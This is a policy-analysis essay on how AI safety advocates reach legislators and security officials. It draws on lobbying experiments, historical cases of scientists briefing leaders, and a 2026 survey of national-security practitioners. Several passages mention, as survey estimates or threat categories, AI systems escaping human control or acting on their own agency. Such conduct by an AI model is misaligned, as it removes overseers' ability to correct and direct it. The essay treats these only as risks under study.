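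One reason may be that politicians have to take positions on many subjects they know little about, so a briefing saves them work, while voters can ignore a policy for years. But a politician who agrees with an advocate may still do nothing because the party leadership objects, a problem voters don't have. For a contested proposal such as a ban on superintelligence, a meeting could have less effect than it would for a veterans' bill, and perhaps less than canvassing has on voters, though we can't tell from the canvassing result.

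Zelizer's study is better evidence for repetition than the doorstep study. When both a legislator and an officemate received the briefing, cosponsorship rose by 11.8 points, more than the 8-point sum of the two separate effects. If the effects simply added up, chance would produce a result that large about 5% of the time, so the two messages apparently reinforced each other.

However, the second message in that experiment came from a colleague. Camp et al. looked at what happened when the same lobbyist sent research about the same issue in two successive years. Legislators tweeted in 2 of 85 cases when they received no research, in 6 of 190 when they received it in one year, and in 1 of 85 when they received it in both. Nine tweets are far too few to draw a conclusion from, but they provide no evidence that just sending the same message again helps.

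The evidence therefore fits the version of the argument in which officials hear the message from different sources. It also suggests that advocates don't have to deliver the message every time themselves. An advocate with time for two more meetings might gain more by briefing two of the official's close colleagues than by meeting the official twice more, especially when a vote is near.

### The Center for AI Policy's 406 meetings

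The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) tried repeated contact on a large scale. It opened in Washington in June 2023 to press Congress for strong AI safety laws, including mandatory audits of the most advanced models and an office with the power to block their release. Its executive director, Jason Green-Lowe, reported in 2025 that CAIP had held 406 meetings with congressional offices in under two years, with about six full-time staff on average. The group ran out of money and closed later that year.

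Green-Lowe wrote that CAIP had half-hour meetings about once a quarter with most of the people responsible for AI policy in the House and Senate. CAIP's 406 meetings over seven quarters were enough to see about 58 people that often, while Congress has 535 voting members, each with an office. CAIP may well have kept in regular touch with the staff who mattered most on AI, but it can't have done so with most offices.

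The most concrete result was that three offices accepted CAIP's changes to bills they were drafting. Green-Lowe did not name the offices but described all three members as fairly senior and influential on AI. The changes included giving a safety office more power and protecting the financial independence of safety officials. None of the bills passed, which Green-Lowe blames on an unusually unproductive Congress.

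That is one accepted change for about every 135 meetings, or for roughly four years of one person's work. This is a harsh way to judge the meetings, because many of them had other purposes. CAIP also endorsed about a dozen bills, and three of the sponsoring offices quoted it in their press releases. It was the only organisation listed as endorsing the Nucleic Acid Screening Act, a bill to help laboratories check who is buying synthetic DNA. Several offices also invited CAIP to propose AI safety measures for the annual defence and spending bills, and it submitted 15.

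The accepted changes are some of the better evidence that meetings with Congress about AI have influenced anything, because CAIP could compare the draft before and after its suggestions. Without CAIP, the offices would probably have kept their original wording for longer, although another group or a committee lawyer might have proposed something similar. Mythos can't have caused the changes, because it came out later, in 2026. The bills died, however, so the changes had no effect on the law.

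CAIP's other results are harder to attribute. It endorsed Representative Tom Kean Jr., who had pledged to promote AI safety. Kean later sent pointed questions to the heads of AI companies in a letter that echoed some of the language in CAIP's survey of candidates. He may have learned about the issue from CAIP, or he may have filled in the survey because he was already interested in it.

Green-Lowe's main argument for the meetings was that senior staff had begun to ask CAIP for advice and would probably do so again if a frightening event made Congress want strong AI laws. Mythos and the attack on Hugging Face were reasonable candidates for such events, but CAIP had closed by then, so nobody found out whether its relationships would have helped much in a crisis. Some staff may have remembered its briefings when they drafted their members' statements in 2026, but a former employee conceded after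 the closure that nobody really knew what CAIP's impact had been.

### What the British briefings led to

ControlAI's supporters have produced more public activity. By May 2026, the House of Lords had held two debates on superintelligence and extinction risk, and a committee had approved a debate among MPs on advanced AI. lgonza credits ControlAI with leading the effort behind the Lords debates. In such debates, peers put their views on the record and a minister replies, but the government does not have to act.

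In March 2026, Alex Sobel, a Labour MP who supports ControlAI's campaign, tabled an amendment known as NC12 to the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. He drafted it with the group's input. It would have let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency that threatened critical infrastructure, national security or human life on a large scale. The minister would also have had to report on possible causes of such emergencies, including the development of superintelligence. Eleven MPs from Labour, the Conservatives and the Welsh party Plaid Cymru co-sponsored the amendment.

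In early May, the House of Commons had still not considered NC12. lgonza nevertheless describes its tabling as the first time Parliament had considered binding powers framed around catastrophic AI risk. That overstates what tabling means, since any MP can put forward an amendment. A backbencher's amendment usually needs the government's support to become law.

ControlAI probably made a difference to NC12. Sobel might have proposed something on AI and data centres anyway, but without a group pressing the idea, an amendment to a cyber security bill would be unlikely to mention superintelligence. The case that ControlAI influenced the Lords debates is weaker. Peers debate AI regularly, so without ControlAI they would probably have held similar debates with less attention to extinction.

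ControlAI had collected about 100 of the 125 signatures before Mythos was released, so the model does not explain most of them either. The September 2026 request for a ban on superintelligence is much harder to separate from events, because by then politicians had heard about Mythos, the Hugging Face attack and Coxon's resignation, as well as ControlAI's briefings.

The government turned that request down, so the briefings have not produced a visible change in British policy. ControlAI had mostly been talking to people who don't make policy. lgonza found only about one documented meeting between the group and a minister from late 2024 to the end of 2025, and none at the department responsible for AI, though ControlAI did brief the prime minister's office. Backbenchers can embarrass ministers and keep a subject under discussion, but ControlAI's results so far are limited to what parliamentarians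 say and propose.

A group that plans to brief every member of a legislature could measure its influence much better by briefing them in random order and comparing those already briefed with those still waiting. If 5% of waiting members would speak publicly about catastrophic AI risk in the next six months, and a briefing raised this to 15%, the group would need about 137 members in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Briefed members might influence friends who were still waiting, as Zelizer's legislators did, which would make the briefings look less effective than they were. But news like that about Mythos would reach both halves at once, so it could not by itself explain a difference between them.

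## Intermediaries in earlier debates over nuclear and biological weapons

The evidence on how to reach heads of government comes from history, because nobody can randomly assign scientists to brief them. Four well-documented cases concern scientists who wanted a government to build, control or give up a weapon. In all four, someone helped the scientist get a hearing. The government did roughly what the scientist wanted in two cases and rejected the advice in the other two.

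### Einstein's letter to Roosevelt, 1939

Early in 1939, physicists found that splitting a uranium atom releases neutrons, which might split more atoms and start a chain reaction. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in New York, feared that Germany would build a bomb this way. The first two attempts to interest the US government failed, as Szilard recalled in *Reminiscences* (1968). In March, the physicist Eugene Wigner phoned a senior Navy official, and Enrico Fermi, who had just won a Nobel Prize, explained the research to a Navy committee. Nothing came of it. A Navy adviser later phoned another physicist to ask whether Fermi was a fascist. In July, Szilard asked that adviser for research money, and the adviser politely refused.

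Szilard then looked for someone who understood how governments worked. He asked Gustav Stolper, a refugee who had sat in the German parliament, and Stolper phoned Alexander Sachs, an economist who had worked for Roosevelt's New Deal. Sachs told Szilard to bypass the government departments and promised to hand Roosevelt a letter in person if Albert Einstein signed it. Szilard drafted short and long versions, and Einstein signed the long one, dated 2 August.

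Roosevelt had reason to trust both Einstein and Sachs. According to the National Archives' *Einstein Letter* (2011), Einstein was famous for his expertise and already knew the Roosevelts, and Sachs had long advised the president on economics. Sachs, the intermediary, could not judge the physics, so the letter also needed Einstein to vouch for the science.

Sachs did not deliver the letter until 11 October. The outbreak of war on 1 September explains only part of the delay, and accounts differ on the cause. OSTI's *Einstein Letter*, a US Energy Department history, says Roosevelt was preoccupied with events in Europe. The Library of Congress (2020) says Sachs feared that the letter would be overlooked or misunderstood, and waited until he could get a meeting. Szilard lost patience with Sachs and agreed with two colleagues to find another route to the White House if nothing happened within two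 weeks.

At the meeting, Sachs read the letter aloud and stressed the danger of a German bomb. In the Nuclear Museum's account, Roosevelt replied that Sachs wanted to make sure "the Nazis don't blow us up", and told an aide that this required action. JTA's *Einstein Revealed as Prime Mover in Development of Atomic Bomb* reports that Sachs described his own role to a Senate committee after the war, so his telling may have shaped the story. But Roosevelt did write to Einstein on 19 October that he had set up a board to investigate uranium, with members from the Army, the Navy and the Bureau of Standards.

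The board achieved little at first. At its meeting on 21 October, the Army's representative said that morale, not weapons, wins wars. Wigner replied that in that case perhaps someone should cut the Army's budget, and the officer agreed to the $2,000 Szilard had requested for graphite. The first funding was $6,000, which the Carnegie Endowment (2005) calls modest. The scientists then heard nothing for over three months, and the money arrived only in the spring of 1940.

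Sachs was probably as useful after meeting Roosevelt as before. In March 1940 Einstein wrote to him that Szilard would publish a method for starting a chain reaction unless the government wanted to stop him. Sachs forwarded the letter to Roosevelt, who suggested another meeting of the board. When its chairman wanted to exclude Szilard and Fermi to preserve secrecy, Sachs protested, and both men attended. In April Einstein again asked for the work to go faster and on a larger scale, in a letter reproduced by Hypertextbook. Szilard and Fermi's university did not get a substantial contract, for $40,000, until that November, almost 13 months after Sachs saw Roosevelt.

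The Nuclear Museum considers the letter vital. It certainly led the government to set up a board, which two approaches to the Navy had failed to do. Its effect on the bomb's development is less clear. Szilard wrote that the American work remained a low priority until British scientists, who were freer to share information with each other, pointed out that a uranium-235 bomb was practical. The British findings would have reached Washington even if Sachs had never met Roosevelt.

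### Niels Bohr, Roosevelt and Churchill, 1944

By 1944 work on the atomic bomb was well advanced, and some scientists had begun to worry about what would follow it. Niels Bohr, a physicist who had escaped from occupied Denmark and was advising the project, wanted the United States and Britain to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb before using it. He hoped this would make international control possible and prevent an arms race.

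Bohr reached Roosevelt through Felix Frankfurter, a Supreme Court justice who knew both men well. Frankfurter raised the subject with the president early in 1944 and thought Roosevelt was interested. In May, British officials and scientists got Bohr a meeting with Winston Churchill. According to Margaret Gowing's official history, *Britain and Atomic Energy 1939–1945*, Churchill spent much of the half hour arguing with his own scientific adviser, Lord Cherwell, and Bohr barely got to make his case. Six days later Bohr sent Churchill a letter, *Bohr Letter to Churchill* (1944), which reported on the project's progress and warned about its effect on international relations.

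Roosevelt met Bohr in August and seemed friendly. But in September he and Churchill signed a note, *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal* (1944), that rejected the idea of telling the world about the bomb in order to bring it under international control. The note also called for enquiries into Bohr's activities.

A few days later Roosevelt questioned Cherwell and Vannevar Bush, who ran American wartime research. *Bush's Memo of Conference* (1944) records that the president was "very much disturbed" about security. He wanted to know how much Bohr knew, whether people trusted him, and how Frankfurter had heard of the project. Bush and Cherwell vouched for Bohr. Bush thought Frankfurter had learned of the project from someone who had once insisted on seeing the president and had met Mrs Roosevelt instead.

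Frankfurter's introduction had therefore made Bohr look like a security risk. A Supreme Court justice is an excellent person to vouch for someone on an open subject, but when the subject is secret, an intermediary who isn't supposed to know about it is evidence of a leak, however much the official likes them.

The message also changed as it passed from person to person. Bush, who had not been at Bohr's meeting with Roosevelt, attributed to Bohr almost the opposite of his actual views. He believed Bohr wanted to use the bomb as a threat against Germany, and wanted the British and Americans to keep the peace after the war by controlling the bomb.

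Bohr would probably have failed whoever introduced him, because Churchill wanted to keep the secret between Britain and the United States, and Roosevelt had strong reasons to stay close to Churchill. Official advisers did not do much better that autumn. Bush and his colleague James Conant had just sent the secretary of war their own memo on what should happen after the war, but Roosevelt did not show any of his advisers the September note, according to OSTI's *International Control*. Unlike Bohr, Bush and Conant could keep raising the subject. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) traces the proposals from those of Bohr, Bush and Conant to the Baruch Plan, the failed postwar American proposal for international control.

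### Szilard and James Byrnes, 1945

Szilard reached similar conclusions in the spring of 1945, when Germany was close to defeat. His memorandum for Roosevelt warned of an arms race with the Soviet Union, suggested delaying the bomb's use, and asked for international controls and a cabinet-level committee to hear scientists' views. Einstein wrote another letter of introduction, although secrecy rules prevented Szilard from telling him what the memorandum was about. Eleanor Roosevelt gave Szilard an appointment for 8 May, but the president died on 12 April.

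Szilard knew many people who could reach Roosevelt but nobody who could reach Harry Truman. He reasoned that a project as large as the Manhattan Project must employ somebody from Kansas City, where Truman had begun in politics, and within three days he had an appointment at the White House. Truman's appointments secretary read Szilard's memorandum and agreed that it was serious. The secretary admitted that he had at first been suspicious of a request that came through Kansas City, perhaps because so many people from there wanted favours.

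Truman had already suggested that Szilard see James Byrnes, a former senior official who was living in South Carolina. Szilard went with two other scientists, including Harold Urey, a Nobel laureate. Byrnes said that Congress would want to know what it had got for the $2 billion spent, and that the Soviet Union might be "more manageable" after seeing American military power. He added that Szilard, as a Hungarian, would surely not want Soviet troops to stay in Hungary. Szilard was worried about a war that could destroy both the United States and the Soviet Union, and he had rarely been so depressed as when he left the meeting.

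Byrnes gave his own account of the meeting in a memoir, *All in One Lifetime* (1958), where he wrote that Szilard's manner and wish to take part in policymaking had made a bad impression. Byrnes was about to become secretary of state, which made him one of the most useful people in the country for Szilard to reach, but Szilard did not know this. He thought Byrnes might be about to take charge of uranium research, and used part of the meeting to discuss how to keep the research teams together, which did not interest Byrnes.

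A better intermediary could have told Szilard what job Byrnes was about to take and what he cared about. Sachs knew Roosevelt well enough to choose which danger to stress, while the contact in Kansas City could only arrange an appointment. But better advice would probably not have been enough to persuade Byrnes. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, had already told him that Russia had no uranium, and Szilard was asking the government to hold back a weapon it had nearly finished paying for.

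### Matthew Meselson and Henry Kissinger, 1969

The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson began to study biological weapons in 1963, as a summer consultant to the US arms control agency. A colonel at Fort Detrick, the Army's biological weapons laboratory, told him that the United States made anthrax spores because they would be cheaper than nuclear weapons. In Statecraft's *How to Ban Biological Weapons*, an interview he gave at 94, Meselson recalls seeing at once that this was the best argument against biological weapons, since a rich country with nuclear weapons has no interest in helping to develop a substitute that anyone could afford.

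The agency's director raised the subject with the president's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy. Bundy had hired Meselson at Harvard and was his friend, but he replied that his staff were too busy. The United States kept its biological weapons for another six years. Meselson also helped organise a petition against them that more than 5,000 scientists signed, according to the Nixon Foundation's *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2012).

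Kissinger, another Harvard professor, became national security adviser in 1969. Meselson knew him from lunches, a monthly seminar on arms control and a conference in Europe, where Meselson had driven him around. After Nixon's election, they ran into each other at Boston airport. Kissinger asked what he should do about "your thing", and Meselson offered to write some papers.

In the interview, Meselson calls Kissinger a good friend. But Meselson (1969) wrote to Kissinger that the *New York Times* had wrongly described them as close friends and neighbours, since he didn't even know where Kissinger had lived. Meselson may have been trying to spare Kissinger embarrassment, which the letter mentions. However close they were, Kissinger read and answered Meselson's letters.

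On 25 November 1969, Nixon renounced biological weapons and promised to destroy the stocks. Meselson phoned Kissinger that evening and asked whether his paper had been useful. Kissinger said it had, because it showed people inside and outside government working together, and added that "we did it quietly", which made it hard to mobilise objections. This comes from a White House record of the call, which Harvard keeps with a letter from Slater (1969), the president of the Salk Institute. Kissinger had reason to be polite, and he didn't say the paper had changed anyone's mind.

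The Pentagon's own doubts explain much of the decision. Michael Guhin, the National Security Council aide who handled the policy review, recalls in the University of Maryland's oral history *The Nixon NSC* (2019) that Melvin Laird, the defence secretary, was the first to ask for it, warning that the policy was becoming a nightmare. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff opposed the change. But the review found that biological weapons offered no compelling military advantage, and the United States had nuclear weapons anyway.

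Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare* suggests two more reasons. The administration was facing criticism for using herbicides in Vietnam, and US planners feared hostile countries would acquire biological weapons as a "poor man's atomic bomb". The second reason is essentially Meselson's argument from 1963, so he may have helped to spread it, but defence planners could easily have thought of it themselves.

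Meselson also reached officials below Kissinger. In July 1969, he co-chaired a private conference on chemical and biological weapons, and Guhin was one of the 29 participants. A month later, Slater wrote to Kissinger that the group thought biological weapons added nothing to the nuclear deterrent. Kissinger replied that the government's study was already well under way, but Guhin, the aide doing the work, had been present for the discussion. Richard Moose, who then worked in Congress, says in the oral history that Guhin and the other staff on the review had the real leverage.

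There is better evidence that Meselson influenced a second decision, on whether the ban covered toxins (poisons made by living things). Nixon's announcement had left this unsettled. In January 1970, Meselson sent Kissinger a paper arguing that the United States should treat toxins as biological weapons. He wrote that nerve gas was already better for most military purposes, and that a toxin programme would encourage poorer countries to start their own. He also quoted a newspaper editorial that said Nixon could hardly have "renounced typhoid only to embrace botulism".

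Kissinger passed the paper to his staff, and Guhin summarised it for him before a meeting with Meselson on 11 February. Within days, Nixon banned toxins regardless of how they were made. According to Meselson, Kissinger had recommended banning only toxins taken from living organisms, and later said that Nixon had cared only about the section on the president's credibility. If so, Kissinger was a useful intermediary even though he had recommended a different policy.

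Meselson's paper probably helped, but it supported an option that Nixon had already been given. The State Department already favoured a complete ban, and Guhin thinks the Pentagon lost more by forcing a separate review of toxins than it would have by accepting the original decision.

### Networks of experts

In a 1992 article, the political scientist Peter Haas looked beyond the few friendships that seem decisive in these cases to larger groups, which he called epistemic communities. These are networks of experts with recognised authority on a subject, who share values, beliefs about causes, standards of evidence and a policy they want to advance. Haas argued that leaders turn to such experts when they are uncertain about a complex problem. The experts' influence lasts if some of them take jobs in government.

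Emanuel Adler applied this idea to nuclear arms control in an article the same year. Around 1960, American strategists and scientists, many of them near Harvard and MIT or at the RAND Corporation, developed the view that rivals could make nuclear war less likely by agreeing to limit certain weapons. Some joined the Kennedy administration and others advised it. Adler argued that their ideas spread to Soviet experts and helped lead to the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which limited defences against missiles.

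Meselson's career shows how such a network works. Paul Doty, a Harvard chemist on the arms control agency's advisory committee, nominated him for his summer job. Meselson recalls that Kennedy appointees would see him because he was a Harvard professor, so he didn't need a separate introduction for each meeting.

The conference where Meselson drove Kissinger around was one of the Pugwash meetings, which began in 1957 and let Soviet and Western scientists discuss weapons as private individuals. In *Unarmed Forces* (1999), Matthew Evangelista argued that these meetings and similar contacts influenced Soviet policy on nuclear tests, missile defence and conventional forces. Outsiders had few ways to reach the Soviet leadership, but a scientist the leader trusted could get quick results because few institutions could block the leader. In the United States, scientists could get meetings more easily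 but needed the support of many more people.

The physicist Evgeny Velikhov, who advised Mikhail Gorbachev, helped American scientists set up equipment near the main Soviet nuclear test site in 1986. This undermined the claim that the Soviet Union would never allow foreigners to verify a test ban. But Gorbachev also wanted to cut military spending and improve relations with the West. Similarly, the cost of missile defences and doubts about whether they worked are a simpler explanation for the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty than anything scientists said at the Pugwash conferences.

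The theory of epistemic communities fits the two failures reasonably well. Churchill and Byrnes knew what they wanted, so they had little reason to defer to experts. But historians usually judge how uncertain a leader was after they know what the leader did. Advocates of strong AI regulation also lack the expert agreement that Haas described, because eminent AI researchers disagree about how likely a catastrophe is. An official who asks two of them may end up more uncertain and still not know whom to follow.

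### Are these cases typical?

Historians write about Sachs because Roosevelt acted on the letter, and the *New York Times* was interested in Meselson because Nixon had just renounced biological weapons. Looking only at successes like these would make introductions seem effective even if most of them achieved nothing. The failures of Bohr and Szilard help to correct this bias, as do several lesser-known attempts by the same people.

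| Date | Approach | Did the scientist get a hearing? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 1939 | Wigner phones the Navy for Fermi | Yes | None |
| July 1939 | Szilard asks a Navy adviser for money | No | Polite refusal |
| October 1939 | Sachs takes Einstein's letter to Roosevelt | Yes, through Sachs | A board and $6,000 |
| May 1944 | British advisers get Bohr a meeting with Churchill | Yes | None |
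| August 1944 | Frankfurter gets Bohr a meeting with Roosevelt | Yes | Rejection and enquiries into Bohr |
| May 1945 | A contact in Kansas City helps Szilard reach the White House, then Byrnes | Yes | None |
| About 1963 | The arms control agency's director writes to Bundy | No | None |
| 1969 | Meselson sends papers to Kissinger | Yes | Nixon renounces biological weapons, mostly for other reasons |
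| Early 1970 | Meselson sends Kissinger the toxin paper | Yes | Nixon bans toxins |

Everyone except Szilard in July 1939 had some help from an intermediary or already knew the official. Seven of the nine approaches got a hearing, but only three were followed by roughly what the scientist had asked for. Bundy's reply shows that having a friend in the right job was not enough in 1963. Meselson knew him at least as well as he knew Kissinger, and had the same argument, but by 1969 the defence secretary also wanted a review.

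All three successful requests were easy for the president to grant. Roosevelt gave up very little by creating a board, the Pentagon already had doubts about biological weapons, and no country seemed to have toxin weapons ready for use. Guhin got the biological weapons review because, as a colleague told him, nobody else wanted it. By contrast, Bohr and Szilard asked leaders to change their plans for the most important weapon of the war.

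The failures therefore show that a good introduction does not guarantee that a leader will be persuaded. They don't show whether introductions improve the odds, because that would require a comparison with scientists who had none, whose attempts leave fewer records. In July 1945, about 70 scientists signed Szilard's petition asking Truman not to use the bomb without first giving Japan a chance to surrender. They sent it through official channels, and the Army delayed it until it was too late for Truman to see it. A direct appeal can thus be stopped before it reaches the leader, but Szilard had already met Byrnes through an introduction and failed to change Byrnes's mind.

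A fairer test would start with every known attempt by scientists in a given period to warn a government about a weapon, including letters that nobody answered. Historians could then record how each message arrived, what it asked for and what the official already thought, before looking at the result. The petitions and unanswered letters in presidential libraries would be a good place to start, though officials have probably thrown away many of the messages the study would need most.

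## Whom national-security officials believe about AI

When scientists warned governments about nuclear and biological weapons, they were mostly warning the governments that owned them. But private companies build AI systems and know the most about them, so officials judging a warning about AI often depend on the companies it concerns. Officials also hear from advocates who want those companies restrained, and they have reasons to doubt both the companies and the advocates.

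Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to advise officials. Before a public hearing on AI and cyber operations in March 2025, members of a Senate subcommittee held a closed session with US Cyber Command, the defence research agency DARPA and the Pentagon's chief AI office, according to the U.S. Senate transcript. The outside experts who testified in public could not respond to what the senators had heard there. Officials' former colleagues have an advantage because they know roughly what such briefings contain, even after they stop receiving them.

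Security officials also spend much of their time preparing for events they think are unlikely, such as a nuclear attack, so an advocate may not have to show that an AI catastrophe is probable. But most of that planning concerns an enemy who means harm, and officials have less practice with disasters that their own side's software might cause.

### A survey of 111 practitioners

*AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 111 people who work or have worked on US national security. The Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, ran the survey between 30 April and 15 July 2026, after Anthropic announced Mythos but before the public learned of the attack on Hugging Face. About 87% of the respondents had served in government, for a median of ten years.

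| Subject | Answers |
|---|---|
| Top three AI threats to US national security | Misuse by adversaries (72%), automated disinformation (51%), security flaws in AI systems (39%), humans gradually ceding agency to AI (39%) |
| Chance that AI operates outside human control within ten years | Median 33%, with the middle half of answers between 15% and 75% |
| Chance that AI causes a catastrophe killing over 10 million people before 2050 | 26% of respondents put it at 10% or more |
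| Chance that AI causes human extinction within 50 years | Most respondents put it below 1% |
| Speed of AI development against safety | 32% leaned towards safety, 29% towards speed, and 38% chose a balance |
| Arms control agreements for AI-enabled weapons | 61% in favour, 10% against |

Most respondents thought extinction very unlikely, yet fewer than a third put speed ahead of safety, which suggests that officials can support precautions without accepting the most alarming forecast. Support for arms control is weaker evidence of this, since worries about autonomous drones could explain it. Respondents may also have interpreted "outside human control" differently. The gap between a 33% chance of that outcome and a less than 1% chance of extinction suggests that many had in mind something serious but survivable.

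The survey probably overstates concern, because Tkeshelashvili and colleagues recruited people through professional networks. They warn that the sample may include too many people who already consider AI important. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, supported the survey. According to the foreword, the sample size was meant to avoid bias in either direction, but inviting more people from the same networks wouldn't achieve that.

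One headline finding is that 61% put the risk of an AI catastrophe at or above the level they would accept. Only 56 respondents gave concrete answers to both questions, so the 61% is 34 people, nine of whom put the risk in the same range as their limit. A claim made at the launch event was a bigger exaggeration. Mauro (2026), in *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, quotes Tkeshelashvili as saying that respondents were "very confident" AI would operate outside human control within ten years, but their median estimate was one in three. An advocate who repeated Tkeshelashvili's claim to a defence official would deserve to lose some credibility.

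The institute sent 350 invitations, mostly through people it knew, and about 32% led to a completed survey. By comparison, about 5% of invited congressional staff took part in Furnas and colleagues' experiment. The institute also paid $150 for each response and approached different people, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of personal contacts, but it is consistent with the argument for using them. Bridget Williams of the Forecasting Research Institute, who worked on the survey, said at the launch that her organisation had found the group surveyed very difficult to reach.

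In the open-ended answers, many respondents complained that the government depends on AI companies for expertise. One called the policy community "poorly equipped to separate promotional hype from technical reality". Others said companies promise everything while their models fail in security work. Some also rejected AGI and superintelligence as useful ideas for policy. An advocate would probably do better with these people by first describing how a particular system behaved in a test.

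### Former officials who endorse a warning

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US non-profit that expects superintelligence to kill everyone if anyone builds it soon, said in 2024 that it mainly wanted to reach policymakers and their staff. It was especially hopeful about policy advisers who think carefully about risk, particularly those with national-security experience. When a reader asked several times how MIRI's material would reach these people, its communications staff said they were recruiting test readers from suitable audiences and would leave most of the delivery to others. They declined to say more.

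In 2025, MIRI reached former security officials by circulating advance copies of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by its leaders Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. MIRI's *New Endorsements for “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* lists praise from four of them. Jon Wolfsthal, who advised President Obama on nuclear weapons, said the book makes a compelling case that AI would annihilate humanity. R.P. Eddy, a former National Security Council director, told readers to demand guardrails. Suzanne Spaulding, who ran the homeland security department's cybersecurity arm, said people could find the book thought-provoking without agreeing with its predictions.

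Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general, was the most guarded of the four. He doubted that the current path of AI would lead to extinction, but thought it prudent to protect against the worst case. His endorsement may still be the most useful. He was the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, which helped bring AI into the armed forces, so officials who favour military AI can't easily dismiss him as hostile to the technology. By Calvert's reasoning, they should learn more from a warning by someone who shares their leanings. Shanahan also co-wrote the foreword to Tkeshelashvili and colleagues' survey in 2026.

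All four had left government. MIRI reports that many serving officials, legislators and staff praised the book in private but declined to comment publicly. Retired officials can speak more freely, but they no longer attend the meetings where agencies settle policy. No published evidence shows that these endorsements changed a decision. Not all security specialists accepted the book's argument. In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, published in the national-security law publication Lawfare, Kraus (2025) judged that important parts of it remained open.

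### Research bodies, contractors and co-authors

Defence officials are used to getting advice from research organisations. RAND, which began as a project for the US Air Force, still does much of its work for the government. In a February 2025 paper, Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND sorted the dangers of AGI into five national-security problems. One was AI systems that act with their own agency. Others, such as new weapons and shifts in the balance of power, were more familiar. An official could therefore consider loss of control as part of ordinary security analysis.

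Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) also provides expert witnesses to lawmakers. Helen Toner, who works there, served on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023. In testimony published by CSET, she told a House subcommittee about trade secrets and competition in advanced AI. Toner (2026) then explained to senators how one company can use another's model to generate training data. These subjects are far from extinction risk, but they show that a research body earns repeat invitations by answering questions officials are already asking.

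The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a defence think tank, has written for national-security officials about alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. CNAS's *Off Target* (2026) acknowledges how much AI could help national-security users, then treats alignment as a practical difficulty for them. CNAS (2024) had earlier urged companies, officials and journalists to distinguish "catastrophic" from "existential" risks. Describing risks in these terms makes a warning easier to use, but a reader could come away worried about an unreliable targeting system and never think about superintelligence.

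A government contract can put an alarming argument directly before officials. The State Department paid Gladstone AI, a small American company, $250,000 for work that led to a March 2024 report on the dangers of advanced AI. The report warned of an extinction-level threat and proposed making it illegal to train models with more than a certain amount of computing power. It carried a notice that it did not represent the department's views, and neither Congress nor the Biden administration adopted the limit. The contract gave the company access to officials, who could still treat its report as outside advice.

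Advocates can also write with people who already have standing in defence. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) with Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang. Schmidt, the former head of Google, had chaired a national commission on AI and security, and Wang then ran Scale AI, a Pentagon contractor. *Superintelligence Strategy* describes an AI version of nuclear deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. The paper argues that if one state tried to dominate others through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, perhaps with a cyberattack or even a strike on its data centres, and that fear of sabotage should discourage such attempts. It also proposes keeping dangerous AI away from rogue actors and making states more competitive.

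Security officials can understand this proposal in terms they already know. But the comparison with nuclear weapons has a weakness, because rivals would need to know how far an AI project had progressed. The survey's respondents split 39% to 39% on whether reliable warning signs would precede an AGI-like system. Without such signs, a state might strike too late, or attack a harmless project and start a war. Officials might read the proposal because Schmidt and Wang's names are on it, but they would still lack the intelligence needed to carry it out.

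Mark Beall worked on AI at the Pentagon, co-founded Gladstone AI and later joined the AI Policy Network as its head of government affairs. In *DoD & AGI Preparedness*, Beall (2025) told an audience of AI researchers that a cultural gap between Silicon Valley and Washington had left legislators unprepared for AGI. He compared the technologists arriving in Washington in hoodies with American diplomats who had turned up at a German court in 1853 in plain black suits. An official turned advocate can explain each side to the other, but once he represents a campaign, the agencies may give his advice less weight than they did when he was a colleague.

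### Anthropic, Mythos and the Pentagon

By 2025, Anthropic had many of the connections an AI advocate could want. Tarun Chhabra, who had led technology policy on Joe Biden's National Security Council, ran Anthropic's national-security policy. The company had a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million, and American intelligence agencies widely used its models, according to Hindustan Times' *How spy agencies are experimenting with the newest AI models*. The Decoder reports that Anthropic also set up an advisory council that included two former senators, a former deputy director of the CIA and a former acting defence secretary.

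These connections did not prevent a breakdown in relations between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reports that the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's model Claude for "all lawful purposes", while the company refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. In early 2026 the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that blocks military contractors from using its models on defence work. Michael Hayden, a former CIA director, and several retired officers signed a letter against the decision, Gizmodo reports. Former security officials also filed a brief supporting Anthropic, according to the Society for the Rule of Law.

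The Pentagon did not back down. In August a federal court in California ruled against one of the two designations, which had been made under separate laws. In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other, two to one, and accepted the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. Respected validators could argue that the department was misusing its powers, but they could not resolve the disagreement over who decides how the military uses AI. A company that limits how a defence ministry may use its product can easily look like an unreliable supplier, even if its concern about safety is sincere.

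The same department nevertheless wanted Anthropic's technology. In April, Anthropic gave about 40 organisations access to its Mythos model but withheld it from the public because it was so good at finding ways to attack software. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the National Security Agency (NSA), which is part of the Pentagon, was among the users. Senior White House officials met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Civilian agencies also wanted access, since the Energy and Treasury departments have to help protect the electricity grid and the banks.

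Some of these officials disliked Anthropic. Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) reports that one accused the company of "fear tactics" and said it was using Mythos to "find friendly ears in the government", but added that it was succeeding. Officials who considered the company's leaders "woke doomsters" still thought its tools were among the best. They could watch the model find flaws in software, so they didn't have to trust Anthropic's judgement about the future.

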